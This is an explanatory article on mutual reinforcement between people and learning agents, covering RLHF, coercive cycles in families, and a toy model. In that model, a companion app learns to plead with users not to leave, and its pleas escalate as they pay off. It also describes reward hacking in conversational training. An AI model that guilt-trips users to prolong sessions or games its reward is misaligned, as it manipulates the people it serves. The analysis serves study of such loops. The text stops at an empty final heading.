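# Bidirectional reinforcement between a learning agent and the humans who reward it

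## How a person and a learning agent can reward each other

In mutual reinforcement, or bidirectional reinforcement, two parties each do things that make the other's behaviour more frequent. Psychologists have long studied it between people, such as parents and children. It can also arise between a person and a learning agent, a program that changes its behaviour to get more of a reward signal. Many recommender systems, which pick videos, news or products for a user, are learning agents, and developers train chatbots with related methods. When the reward signal comes from people's reactions, people train the program, and it may also train them by giving them things they like or dislike.

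Suppose a user pastes a short poem into a chatbot, the chatbot replies that the second stanza is lovely, and the user clicks a heart under the reply. The user has received praise, and the developer has received a data point that can serve as reward when it trains the next version. The user may then share more poems, and the next version may praise more of them. Neither change is certain, because the user may have found the praise hollow and the developer may never train on hearts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper by Meta researchers, describes a method for training on them.

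The order of events matters too. The praise came after the poem and before the click on the heart, so if it strengthens anything, it strengthens the sharing of poems. Clicking would become more frequent only if something welcome followed it.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement

These terms come from operant conditioning, the branch of psychology associated with B. F. Skinner, which explains how often an act occurs by what has followed it in the past. In positive reinforcement, an act becomes more frequent because something welcome follows it, as when a man tells a joke at dinner, the other guests laugh, and he tells it again the week after. In negative reinforcement, an act becomes more frequent because something unpleasant stops, as when a driver fastens the seat belt and the chime goes quiet. Punishment makes an act less frequent, so a driver who finds a parking ticket on the windscreen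 will probably park there less. Readers confuse negative reinforcement with punishment so often that textbooks, among them Macmillan's *Skinner's Experiments* and LOUIS Pressbooks' *Operant Conditioning*, explain that "negative" means something is taken away, not that something is bad.

When an act no longer brings the result that sustained it, the act fades, which is called extinction. Skinner (1953), in *Science and Human Behavior*, gave the example of a writer whose manuscripts are all rejected until he can no longer write. Reward can also be intermittent, as when a child asks for sweets on every trip to the supermarket and the father gives in about one time in five. Acts rewarded this way tend to survive a run of failures, because failure was always part of the pattern. Most rewards that people give each other are intermittent, if only because people are busy or not paying attention.

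Skinner defined reinforcers strictly by their effect, writing that "the only defining characteristic of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces". To find out whether praise reinforces sharing poems, a researcher has to count how often someone shares poems, make praise depend on sharing, and count again. The evidence is stronger if sharing rises when the researcher gives praise and falls when the researcher withholds it. Skinner argued that asking people is a poor substitute because they often don't see what keeps them doing something.

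In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), users described both kinds of reinforcement. They sought out gratifying conversations, and they used the chatbot to relieve loneliness or stress. These accounts suggest where to look for reinforcement, but they do not pass Skinner's test because nobody varied the consequence and observed whether the behaviour changed.

The test also depends on contingency, the degree to which a consequence varies with what the person did. Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, argue that approval that arrives whatever the user writes teaches the user little about which apology would repair a friendship or which message would hurt. The paper is a perspective piece without data, but its reasoning follows directly from the definitions. However, praise that follows every message still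 depends on the user sending one, so it may make the user open the app much more often without improving the poems.

### How an agent learns from reward

A learning agent has a policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that reads the temperature and, at first, switches the heater on or off at random. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Over many trials, training makes the choices that led to reward more probable, and the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold. This resembles operant conditioning, but "reward" here is a number in a calculation and implies no feeling. Engineers also decide what counts as reward for the thermostat, whereas the only way to find out what counts as reward for a person is to apply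 Skinner's test.

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a question about insomnia, so chatbot developers rely on human judgment. In the standard method, paid annotators compare answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output. The chatbot then answers prompts from a dataset, and the reward model scores the answers. Training adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the canonical example from 2022, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage, according to Lambert.

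Annotators are unlikely partners in mutual reinforcement because they mostly judge answers to questions in which they have no stake, and their involvement ends there. Training on user feedback instead uses the reactions of the people for whom the system produced the output. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) adopts a distinction from earlier surveys between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, as with a thumbs-up, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression, which the system has to interpret. With either kind, it can be hard to tell what the person was reacting to. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) points out that human feedback always lags behind the act and may refer to one moment or to a whole sequence. If a user puts a heart on a reply about their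 poem, for example, they might be rewarding the praise or a useful correction two lines further down.

How far ahead the training looks matters as much as who supplies the reward. An agent in the general setting maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0, only the immediate reaction counts, and the training is myopic. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away still counts for about 35% of its face value, and the training is long-horizon.

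Standard chatbot training is more myopic than its usual discount factor, γ = 1, would imply. Each episode ends after a single answer, and that answer doesn't affect the next prompt, so the total reward can't reflect anything the user does later.

Newer methods lengthen the episode from a single answer to a conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the whole conversation so far as the situation and gives a reward only when a particular outcome occurs, such as a purchase. An early remark can then be credited with a purchase many turns later, so the policy can learn to influence the customer's state of mind in between. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scores every reply in a conversation and training uses the average. The longer conversations did not prevent reward hacking, which means raising the measured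 reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The policy fell into some of the same habits as in single-answer training, such as stacking several questions in one reply. The user in that experiment was simulated, so the results show how the agent learns but not how a person would.

The reward signal itself can also create a long horizon. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* lists whether the user returns to the chatbot the next day among the reactions a developer could use. A policy trained on that label one answer at a time would look myopic, but its reward would still depend on what the person did a day later.

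### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

In **one-way influence**, the simplest kind, a system's output changes a person but the person's response doesn't change the system, as with a billboard. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) cites online studies with 3.5 million people in which messages tailored to a person's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or impersonal ones. A researcher can establish one-way influence by comparing people who saw the output with similar people who did not, even if the system doesn't change during the study.

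In a **feedback loop through data**, a system learns from data that its own earlier outputs helped to produce. Suppose a recommender shows someone mostly cooking videos. The person clicks on a few because little else is on offer, and after the next update the recommender shows even more cooking videos, though the person's tastes may not have changed. To identify this kind of loop, an observer needs to see that the outputs affected the data and that the data then altered later outputs, but not that the person changed.

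**Mutual reinforcement** requires each side's behavior to change because of its consequences. In the poem example, praise must increase because hearts follow it, and sharing must increase because praise follows it. Breaking each link separately gives better evidence of this than seeing both increase, since a school holiday could cause both increases. If the developer stops counting hearts, later versions of the chatbot should praise less, and if the chatbot stops praising, people should share fewer poems.

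A chatbot's developer typically pools one user's heart reaction with those of many others, and the update arrives later in a model that everyone uses. The reinforcement then runs between a population of users and a shared policy, so a single person's chat history may show how the chatbot rewarded that person without showing how the person's feedback changed the chatbot.

Mutual adaptation can look much like mutual reinforcement. Participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) talked over several sessions with a chatbot, Day, which asked for more when they gave short or evasive replies and dropped topics when they set clear limits. The participants learned when to let Day lead the conversation and when to lead it themselves. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) claims more broadly that the user and the chatbot are both different at interaction 500 from how they were at interaction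 10, which may well be right. But a chatbot whose policy never changes will also adjust to its user, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. Such adjustment doesn't show whether either party's behaviour became more frequent because of what followed it.

A **coercive cycle** is a form of mutual reinforcement in which one party does something the other dislikes, the other yields, and the unpleasantness stops. The first party is rewarded for the unpleasant act when the other yields, and the second is rewarded for yielding by the relief that follows. Psychologists identified this pattern in families, where tantrums and parental surrender can reinforce each other. To identify a coercive cycle, an observer has to see the whole sequence and then see both the unpleasant act and the yielding become more frequent because of it, so a rude user and a compliant chatbot are not enough. A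 program can't feel relief in the way a parent does, so if the chatbot is the party that yields, the equivalent would be a training process that scores giving in above standing firm. The roles could also be reversed, with an app that sends nagging notifications until the user opens it.

### Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman's framework

Burr and colleagues start with a program whose reward depends on what its user does. The program chooses an action, such as which video to recommend or how to lay out a page of prices. The user's response reveals something about their preferences and determines how much reward the program receives. The program learns from this, and the cycle repeats.

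They describe both parties with the same model of choice. Each has a set of available actions, A, some beliefs about what will follow from an action, and a utility for each outcome. In a situation s, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) · U(a, s′)

where P(s′ | a, s) is the probability that the action leads to the new situation s′, and the sum runs over everything that might happen. Each party picks the action with the highest total, or tries to, since neither has the time or information to do the sum properly. The program's utility might be the share of users who click. The user's might be entertainment or an answer to a question. The authors' four kinds of influence act on different parts of the user's side of this calculation.

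| Kind of influence | What it changes for the user | Example | Does the user gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | The value of what is on offer | A news site offers articles that fit the reader's interests | Usually, and so does the program |
| Nudging | The mental shortcuts by which people choose | A pre-selected option, or a well-timed reminder | Sometimes |
| Coercion | The set of available actions | A promotional video that the user cannot skip | Rarely |
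| Deception | The user's estimate of what an action will bring | Clickbait | No |

Trading fits mutual reinforcement most closely, and it shows that such a loop can be harmless. When a reader returns to a site because its articles are good, and the site learns to offer good articles, they reinforce each other and both are better off. Coercion in this framework differs from a coercive cycle. An unskippable video is coercive because it restricts the user's options, even if nobody's behaviour changes afterwards.

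Problems arise when the reward is a poor measure of what the user wants. Burr and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which researchers trained an algorithm on the headlines that readers of several news outlets, including the BBC, had clicked most. When the algorithm ranked 33 outlets by their appeal to the BBC's audience, it placed tabloids such as the *Daily Mirror* and the *Daily Mail* above the BBC, even though these readers had chosen the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that a system that learns from clicks may learn what people cannot resist. A less worrying explanation is also possible, since people choose a news outlet for more than its headlines.

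The framework treats people's own learning as a second-order effect. A program rewarded for immediate clicks may, as a side effect, change what its users believe or want. A change in what they want is called a preference shift. If the new preferences lead to more of the same clicks, the result is a positive feedback loop, in which a change leads to more of itself. In a negative feedback loop the change dies down, as when a search engine answers a question and the user leaves. (Neither term refers to positive or negative reinforcement.) The paper also gives an example of intermittent reward in phone design, where pulling down on the screen sometimes brings a new notification and sometimes doesn't. In 2018, the paper judged the evidence insufficient to say whether any of this amounts to addiction.

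The framework's assumption that people cannot converse with such programs, and must respond with clicks, likes and shares, is now out of date. Chatbots have removed that limit, and a program can now offer praise, sympathy or an apology, all of which people use to reinforce one another.

We can use this kind of framework to identify which loops are possible, but it is harder to establish which ones occur. When two learners reward each other, does their behaviour stabilise or escalate? Does training on people's reactions favour policies that change those people? Has any experiment shown an agent changing the person who trains it, and do recommender systems and chatbots already do this at scale? It is also unclear whether the coercive cycles seen in families have any counterpart between people and AI systems, how an outsider could detect either kind of loop, and what would interrupt it.

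## Coercive cycles in families

The idea of a coercive cycle comes from research on aggressive children that began in Oregon in the mid-1960s. *Epidemiological research on parent–child conflict in the United States* (Parra-Cardona, Yeh and Anthony, 2017) says that many earlier studies of parent–child conflict had been sociological. The psychologist Gerald Patterson and his colleagues instead watched families and recorded what each person did and what happened next.

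Patterson concluded that family members can teach one another to be aggressive without meaning to. He called this "basic training" and saw each person in it as both victim and architect. Researchers first tested the idea on boys and older children, but *Coercive family processes*, a later replication with five-year-olds, found that it fitted girls about as well as boys.

### One tantrum, step by step

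Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025), in *Annual Research Review*, illustrate the cycle with a child who wants sweets in a supermarket. Each step changes what the child or the parent is likely to do next time.

| Step | What happens | Effect on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | The child asks for sweets. | None yet. |
| Refusal | The parent says no. | Asking has earned the child nothing, so asking weakens a little. |
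| Tantrum | The child screams and other shoppers turn round. | The noise and embarrassment punish the parent for refusing. |
| Giving in | The parent hands over the sweets. | The sweets reward the screaming (positive reinforcement), and so does the end of the argument (negative reinforcement). |
| Quiet | The child stops screaming. | Relief rewards the parent for giving in (negative reinforcement). |

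The parent may shout at the child later, in the car. Hyde and colleagues point out that this does little good, because the sweets came at once and the punishment came after the child had stopped.

On the next trip, they expect the parent either to give in sooner or to try to hold out, in which case the child goes further than before. Suppose we could score tantrums from 1 to 10, and the parent gave in last week at 4. This week the parent tries to be firm. The child has no reason to begin with a 2, which didn't work last time, so the child starts near 4, gets nothing, and escalates to 6, when the parent gives in again. Because a 6 worked after a 4 failed, the child learns to scream louder. The parent didn't hold out long enough for the screaming to fade. If the parent had given in at once, tantrums might have become more frequent but no louder, since a whimper would have been enough.

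Parents can coerce too. If a parent shouts and the child goes quiet, the quiet rewards the parent for shouting. Hyde and colleagues describe parents who respond harshly now and then. This has some success at first, but then the child learns to ignore it or to escalate in turn. They also stress that neither side needs to plan this, because people pick up these habits without noticing and act on them in the heat of the moment, often against their own wishes. Meanwhile, parent and child spend less pleasant time together, which gives both less reason to be agreeable.

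### Relative reinforcement and the matching law

How often tantrums succeed matters, but so does how well milder behavior works. A child has little reason to scream if asking nicely works just as well. Relative reinforcement is how often an unpleasant act succeeds compared with milder acts in the same situation.

The idea rests on the matching law, a regularity that psychologists found in experiments where animals chose between two sources of reward. The animals divided their behaviour roughly in proportion to what each source paid:

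B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the rates of the animal's two behaviors, and R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which each brings a reward.

Suppose two children, Maya and Tom, each have tantrums that succeed four times in ten. Maya's polite requests succeed eight times in ten, and Tom's succeed once in ten. The formula predicts that Maya will have a tantrum in 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or a third, of conflicts and Tom in 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, although tantrums work equally well for both. It also predicts that Tom's parents could reduce his tantrums by saying yes more often when he asks politely, even if they gave in to tantrums as often as before.

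Real choices are less tidy, and the usual form of the law has two extra terms. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026) gives it as

log(B₁ / B₂) = a · log(R₁ / R₂) + log b

where a measures how sensitive the individual is to the difference in reward and b captures any bias towards one option for other reasons, such as a child finding it hard to ask politely when tired. In animal experiments a is typically about 0.8, which means that behaviour is somewhat more evenly spread than strict matching implies. With that value and no bias, the predictions become about 36% for Maya and 75% for Tom.

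The example applies the matching law a little loosely. The law concerns rewards earned per hour, not the odds of success per attempt, and a child who was purely calculating would always use the tactic with the better odds. Researchers have to observe families to find out whether they behave as if they were matching.

In *Individual differences in social aggression*, Snyder and Patterson (1995) observed ten aggressive boys and ten nonaggressive boys with their mothers, for ten hours per pair. They calculated how likely a mother was to end a conflict after each of her son's tactics, relative to his other tactics. In a later period, the boys tended to use the tactics that had ended conflicts earlier. Mothers likewise tended to use the tactics that had worked on their sons. How well aggressive tactics worked relative to other tactics also differed between the aggressive and nonaggressive boys'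 families.

This is close to the evidence required to support the theory, because the reinforcement came before the behaviour and the pattern held for both mothers and sons. But the study had only twenty pairs, and the researchers didn't experimentally change which behaviours were reinforced. If a boy screams a lot and his mother gives in a lot in every period, her earlier giving in will predict his later screaming even if it didn't cause it.

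### Following families for years

If coercive cycles build up over childhood, studies that follow children for years should show signs of them. Some evidence comes from outside the home. In *Peer deviancy training and peer coercion* (2008), a study of 267 boys and girls, coercion by other children in kindergarten predicted more overt conduct problems in third and fourth grade.

The most informative analyses of families compare each family with its own average. They test whether a child behaves worse than usual after a period when the parent has been harsher than usual. This controls for stable differences between families, such as poverty or genes, that could otherwise make harsh parenting and aggression correlate.

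Speyer, Hang and colleagues (2022) studied 14,037 British children at ages 3, 5 and 7 in *The role of harsh parenting practices in early‐ to middle‐childhood socioemotional development*. Conduct problems at 3 predicted more shouting, smacking and telling off at 5. Harsh parenting did not predict more conduct problems at either later age. It did predict more hyperactivity and inattention, and between 5 and 7 the prediction ran both ways. Speyer and colleagues interpret their results as support for Patterson's theory. That seems generous, since the theory is mainly about aggression and defiance, and for those the study found only that the child's behavior predicted the parent's.

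*Bidirectional associations between parental negativity and child externalising problems* (Raw, Heron and colleagues, 2025) studied 9,943 families in another British cohort when the children were 4, 7 and 8. It measured the child's behaviour by combining conduct problems with hyperactivity. Between 7 and 8, parent and child influenced each other, with standardised effects of 0.13 to 0.15. (An effect of 0.13 means that a rise of one standard deviation in one predicts a rise of 0.13 standard deviations in the other.) Between 4 and 7, the effects were only 0.01 to 0.03. This may be because the earlier gap was nearly three years and the later one sixteen months, so an influence could have faded before the next questionnaire. Long gaps can't explain every null result, though. Speyer and colleagues describe a study by Besemer and colleagues that assessed 503 parents and sons every six months from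 age 6 to 13 and found no effect in either direction.

A more serious problem is that none of these studies measured how often parents gave in. Speyer and colleagues asked mostly about punishment, and Raw and colleagues used three yes-or-no statements, one of which was that the child "gets on my nerves". A parent who never raised their voice and always gave in would look harmless on both. The surveys therefore test the prediction that harshness and bad behaviour worsen each other over years, but provide little evidence about the exchange in the supermarket.

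In *Parental Self-Efficacy and Child Externalizing and Internalizing Problems during Wartime*, Balkanyi-Nehora and Jedwab (2025) surveyed 226 Israeli mothers in early 2024. Some items asked about giving in, such as letting the child do things the mother opposes in order to get "some quiet time". Mothers who agreed more with these items reported more aggression and defiance in their children, with a correlation of 0.38. But power struggles, in which neither side gives way, had the same correlation. The mothers also answered everything in one sitting, so the survey can't show whether giving in makes children more difficult or difficult children make mothers more likely to give in.

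Coercive cycles may develop in only some families, a difference that averages may hide. In a study that Hyde and colleagues review, Kochanska and Kim found that anger-prone toddlers drew more forceful discipline and later had more conduct problems, but only when the attachment between parent and child was insecure.

### Teenage couples in conflict

Mitnick, Slep and colleagues (2026), in *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?*, looked for coercion on a scale of seconds. They recruited 209 couples aged 14 to 18 in and around New York City who had been together for 17 months on average. During a three-hour visit, each couple spent twenty minutes discussing disagreements they had chosen and did tasks meant to cause friction, such as building a Lego model under time pressure with one arm behind the back. Coders who did not know the hypotheses labelled each person's behaviour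 every five seconds, for instance as hostile, positive or constructive.

In Patterson's theory, hostility is rewarded when it ends the conflict, but many of these couples never reached the end of one. Mitnick and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller event, in which one partner turned hostile and the other, who was already hostile, stopped being hostile within five seconds. For example, if Ana is sniping at Leo about his phone, and she stops when he snaps at her, that counts as a reward for Leo's snapping. For each person, the researchers estimated how much more likely the partner was to back down after that person escalated than at other times.

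Both partners also filled in questionnaires about insults, slaps and more severe aggression over the past year. For each person, the researchers used the higher of the person's own report and the partner's report. The table gives the correlations between this aggression and what the coders saw.

| Behaviour in the laboratory | Psychological aggression | Physical aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Partner backs down after an escalation | 0.129 | 0.159 |
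| Hostile relative to non-hostile behaviour | 0.130 | 0.112 |
| Partner answers hostility with hostility | −0.039 | −0.009 |

All the correlations are small, and only those in the first two rows are statistically significant. A correlation of 0.159 accounts for about 2.5% of the variation between people in physical aggression, and Mitnick and colleagues could not distinguish the explained share from zero when they tested it. They also found that people whose partners rewarded their escalations tended to reward their partners' escalations in return (a correlation of 0.299), as one would expect if two people were training each other.

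A single visit makes it hard to tell what caused what. The questionnaires covered aggression that took place before the laboratory visit, so the supposed effect preceded the measured cause. Someone whose partner has hit them may well learn to back down quickly, in which case the violence would cause the yielding.

The score also counts how often a possible reward followed an escalation, but it doesn't show that the reward made escalations more frequent, which Skinner's test requires. One visit also can't show whether a couple's arguments start out more intense each month. And because the researchers reported each correlation separately, we don't know whether backing down adds any information beyond the couple's general level of hostility. Mitnick and colleagues propose following couples over time, with daily diaries, to see whether the rewards come before the violence.

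### Trials of parent training

A randomised trial can partly avoid this problem. If researchers randomly choose which parents learn new ways of responding, the trained and untrained families start out alike on average, including in their genes. Parent management training grew out of this kind of research. It typically teaches parents to praise good behaviour, set clear rules and stop rewarding tantrums. Raw and colleagues describe such programmes as recommended practice.

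The Family Check-Up is one such parenting programme. In *Trajectories and Predictors of Children's Early-Starting Conduct Problems*, Shaw, Galán and colleagues followed 731 toddlers from families at risk, in a trial of the programme that also used genetic data. According to Hyde and colleagues, the programme's effect depended on the child's polygenic score, which adds up many small genetic influences. Among children at high genetic risk, those in the programme were more likely to have few conduct problems throughout ages 2 to 14, while those in the control group were more likely to have many. The programme made no difference to the course of conduct problems among children at low genetic risk.

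A Dutch trial gave weaker support for training parents. In *Bidirectional Effects between Parenting and Aggressive Child Behavior*, te Brinke, Deković and colleagues (2016) studied 267 children with raised levels of aggression at 48 schools. One group had eight individual sessions on anger and on how they read other people's intentions. A second group had the same sessions, and their parents also received training, which could include ignoring bad behaviour and rewarding good behaviour. A third group received nothing. The children's training reduced aggression in earlier analyses, but adding the parents' training did not directly reduce it further.

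In the treated groups, as children became less aggressive, they reported that their mothers were warmer and less explosive. In the untreated group, changes in the children's aggression were unrelated to changes in how they described their mothers. The links appeared even when only the child received training, so the children's behavior probably had some influence on their mothers, with calmer children being easier to treat kindly. This is consistent with a feedback loop between parent and child, but it isn't specific evidence that the loop involves tantrums and parents giving in to them.

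The trials are good evidence that changing how parents respond can change some children's behaviour, but weaker evidence for Patterson's mechanism, because parents in these programmes change many things at once. A child might improve because of the extra praise or because the house has become more predictable. To test the mechanism, researchers would have to change only how often tantrums succeed compared with polite requests, and see whether tantrums fell in proportion.

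### Rival explanations

An irritable parent may have an irritable child because they share genes, even if neither has trained the other. Hyde and colleagues attribute about 50% of the differences in antisocial behaviour to genes. In a meta-analysis they cite, children's own genes accounted for over 40% of the variation in the harsh parenting they received, presumably because some children are harder to stay calm with.

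Adoption and twin studies help separate the effects of parenting from those of shared genes. Adoptive parents share no genes with the child by descent, yet in one adoption cohort parental harshness and callous behaviour in the child each predicted the other between 27 and 54 months of age. Among identical twins, the twin who received harsher treatment had more conduct problems. However, one twin study attributed the link between harsh parenting and callous traits almost entirely to genes. Genetic influence is still partly compatible with coercion theory, because a child's inherited temperament can provoke the parent and so contribute to the cycle.

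People may be hostile in retaliation for hostility they have just received, rather than because hostility has been rewarded. Mitnick and colleagues tested this and found no detectable relation between answering hostility with hostility and violence in their couples. However, they note that Capaldi and colleagues found more of this retaliation in violent couples aged 17 to 20. Five-second intervals would also miss retaliation that comes an hour later.

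Teenagers and toddlers are both still learning self-control, and those who struggle with it will probably be hostile in many situations. This would explain why overall hostility predicted aggression about as well as backing down did. It explains less well why the boys in Snyder and Patterson's results favoured the particular tactics that had worked on their mothers. A child might also keep having tantrums because they feel better afterwards, even if nobody ever gives in. Byrd, Kahhale and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding contingency learning models of aggression in youth*, include relief from one's own negative emotion among the consequences that can maintain aggression. They also caution that researchers still have limited ability to predict when aggression will occur or explain why it persists.

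Wahler and Dumas proposed in 1986 that children with erratic parents misbehave partly because misbehaviour reliably gets a reaction, and a predictable scolding may be easier to live with than not knowing what comes next. In *Inconsistent parenting* (1989), Gardner observed preschoolers at home and found that mothers of children with conduct problems were inconsistent in a larger share of conflicts than other mothers were. This finding fits both the predictability hypothesis and coercion theory, because inconsistent parents are hard to predict and also give in some of the time, which rewards misbehaviour intermittently.

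*Sequential analyses in coercive mother child interaction* tested coercion theory and the predictability account on 302 hours of observation of 25 abusive and 25 nonabusive mothers with their children. The predictions of both held in each group, and both may be true. If a parent scolds every time and never gives in, however, coercion theory predicts that the misbehaviour will fade, whereas the predictability account allows it to continue.

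### Five tests for a coercive cycle

Given these alternatives, an observer should ask for several things before saying that any pair, whether a mother and son or a person and a program, is in a coercive cycle.

1. The unpleasant act stops when the other party yields. If a child goes on screaming with the sweets in hand, giving in has brought no relief, and the child may just be exhausted.

2. Yielding becomes more frequent because of the relief it brings. A parent who gives in more often each month might only be getting more tired. If relief is responsible, the parent should give in less once giving in no longer buys any quiet.

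3. The unpleasant act grows more than milder alternatives do. If screaming and polite requests both double, the child probably just wants more sweets. The observer needs to know how often each of them pays, which can be calculated from video of a family or, in principle, from chat logs.

4. Both parties change because of the exchange. A house move or a shared temperament could make a parent and child more difficult at the same time. As with any mutual reinforcement, breaking each link separately gives the best evidence.

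5. Intensity rises across episodes. Almost any argument gets louder before it ends, so the comparison has to be between the start of one episode and the start of the next, over weeks or months. If everything else on this list holds but the starting level stays flat, the pair is in a coercive cycle that has settled down, as when a parent hands over the sweets at the first whimper.

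## A simple model of two learners who reinforce each other

A parent and child change at the same time and for several reasons, so it is hard to tell how much their interactions contribute to those changes. A small model can leave out the other reasons. The one below uses invented numbers for illustration and does not describe any real app.

Suppose someone chats every evening with a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner, and then types a goodbye. The app answers with a plea ("Already? I'll be lonely without you") with probability q, and otherwise answers plainly ("Sleep well!"). The person stays a while longer with probability s after a plea and b after a plain reply. Staying rewards the app, because its developer counts longer sessions as success. After a plea, both staying and leaving bring the person some relief, since the pleading stops either way. The relief from staying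 counts as 1 and the relief from leaving as r.

Both sides learn by a linear rule that Cross (1973) brought into economics in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*. When an act pays off, its probability moves part of the way towards 1, and the probabilities of the alternatives shrink so that the total stays at 1. The size of the step is a learning rate (A for the app, B for the person) multiplied by the payoff, so the probabilities don't change when the payoff is zero.

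Let A = B = 0.2, q = 0.2, s = 0.3, b = 0.2 and r = 0.5. A goodbye then has four possible outcomes.

| App's reply | Person | Probability | Change in q | Change in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plea | Stays | 0.06 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Plea | Leaves | 0.14 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Plain | Stays | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Plain | Leaves | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding up gives an expected change of +0.0032 in q and +0.0042 in s. In symbols, the same sums are

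change in q = A·qs(1 − q) − A·(1 − q)bq = A q(1 − q)(s − b)

change in s = B·qs(1 − s) − B·q(1 − s)rs = B q s(1 − s)(1 − r)

Everything before the last bracket in each line is positive, so the sign of the last bracket determines the direction of change. Pleading grows if s is above b, meaning people stay more often after pleas than after plain replies. If people stay after 30% of pleas but would have stayed 30% of the time anyway, pleading gains the app nothing. Staying grows if r is below 1, meaning staying is better reinforced than leaving.

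Each change also depends on the other party's behaviour. More pleading gives the person more occasions to learn to stay, and more staying raises the average reward for a plea, so both behaviours increase at a growing rate at first. If we follow the average changes, by about the 30th goodbye the app pleads 43% of the time and the person stays after half of all pleas. By about the 60th, both figures are at least 90%.

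Pleading can survive even if s starts below b. If s starts at 15%, pleading falls from 20% to about 18.5% while the person slowly learns to stay, and then it recovers. If s starts at 5%, pleading dies out before the person has learned enough to sustain it.

### When leaving brings more relief

Setting r = 1.5 makes leaving bring more relief than staying. With the other numbers back at their starting values, the expected change in s becomes −0.0042. The expected change in q is still +0.0032, because pleas still get the person to stay more often than plain replies do. (Cross's rule normally uses payoffs between 0 and 1, but with B = 0.2 the largest step is 0.3, which still gives valid probabilities.)

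Pleading therefore keeps growing for about 24 goodbyes while the person is learning to ignore it. It peaks at about 24%, when s has fallen to 20%, and then declines towards zero. The person never quite stops giving in, and s levels off near 5% because pleas become too rare for them to learn any more.

So for more than three weeks of daily goodbyes, someone who watched only the app would see pleading increase and might conclude that the two sides were reinforcing each other. The record of what the person did after each plea would be evidence against this.

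### Mild and strong pleas

So far all pleas are alike, so the model can't show the rise in intensity that is one of the tests for a coercive cycle. Suppose instead that the app has three replies, and that plain, mild and strong ones hold people 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. To keep things simple, the person no longer learns. If xᵢ is the share of goodbyes that get reply i, and fᵢ is how often that reply holds people, Cross's rule gives

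change in xᵢ = A xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

where f̄ is the average of the three rates, weighted by how often the app uses each reply. A reply grows only while it beats that average.

| Stage | Plain | Mild | Strong | Average held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 89% | 10% | 1% | 21% |
| About the 65th goodbye | 53% | 21% | 26% | 30% |
| About the 150th goodbye | 1% | 2% | 97% | 49% |

At the start, both kinds of plea do better than average, so both become more common. As they spread, the average rises, and once it reaches 30%, mild pleas stop spreading and strong ones begin to replace them.

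In this model, pleas can escalate without anyone first holding out against mild ones. Mild pleas work as well as they ever did, and become less common only because strong ones work better. In the supermarket, by contrast, the screams escalated because quieter ones had stopped working.

### Börgers and Sarin's result

Biologists use replicator dynamics to describe how types spread through a population when some reproduce faster than others. Each type's share grows in proportion to how far its reproduction rate exceeds the average. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) showed that a learner can follow the same rule. They applied to games a psychological theory that Bush and Mosteller published in 1951, in which rewards change the probabilities of acts.

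*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that under Cross's rule, as the learning steps shrink towards zero and time speeds up to compensate, the random path of learning converges to the replicator equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time. The companion app doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because the person responds after seeing the reply and b never changes, but the averaging is the same.

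A single pair of learners may not follow the average described by the theorem. With A = 0.2, one successful plea raises q from 0.20 to 0.36, so individual runs would vary widely around the figures above. Börgers and Sarin wrote in an earlier working paper that the learning process matches replicator dynamics only under certain conditions. Without them, it also involves "probability matching", which means choosing each option about as often as it tends to be rewarded instead of settling on the best one.

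Developers don't train chatbots with Cross's rule, so it matters whether the growth conditions hold under other methods. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO, a method that samples several answers to one prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. They sorted answers into good and bad and found that the share p of either kind changes in proportion to [p(1 − p)]², rather than p(1 − p) as in the replicator equation. The direction of change is the same, but rare answers grow much more slowly under GRPO. An answer that the model never gives can't grow at all, since training has nothing to reward. This probably does little to prevent pleading, because chatbots learn to talk from human writing, in which people often beg each other not to go.

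With three replies, the learning rule can also affect whether a reply becomes more or less common. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) calls the replicator equation an idealisation and shows that under ordinary gradient ascent, the basic way of adjusting a model towards higher reward, the push on each answer also depends on how common that answer already is. Suppose the app gives 10% plain replies, 89% mild pleas and 1% strong ones. The average reply holds people 29.2% of the time, so the share of strong pleas grows under Cross's rule. Under gradient ascent that share shrinks at first, because mild pleas beat the average only slightly but are so common that they get the bigger push. Escalation could therefore stall at mild pleas for some time.

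### Where real systems break the assumptions

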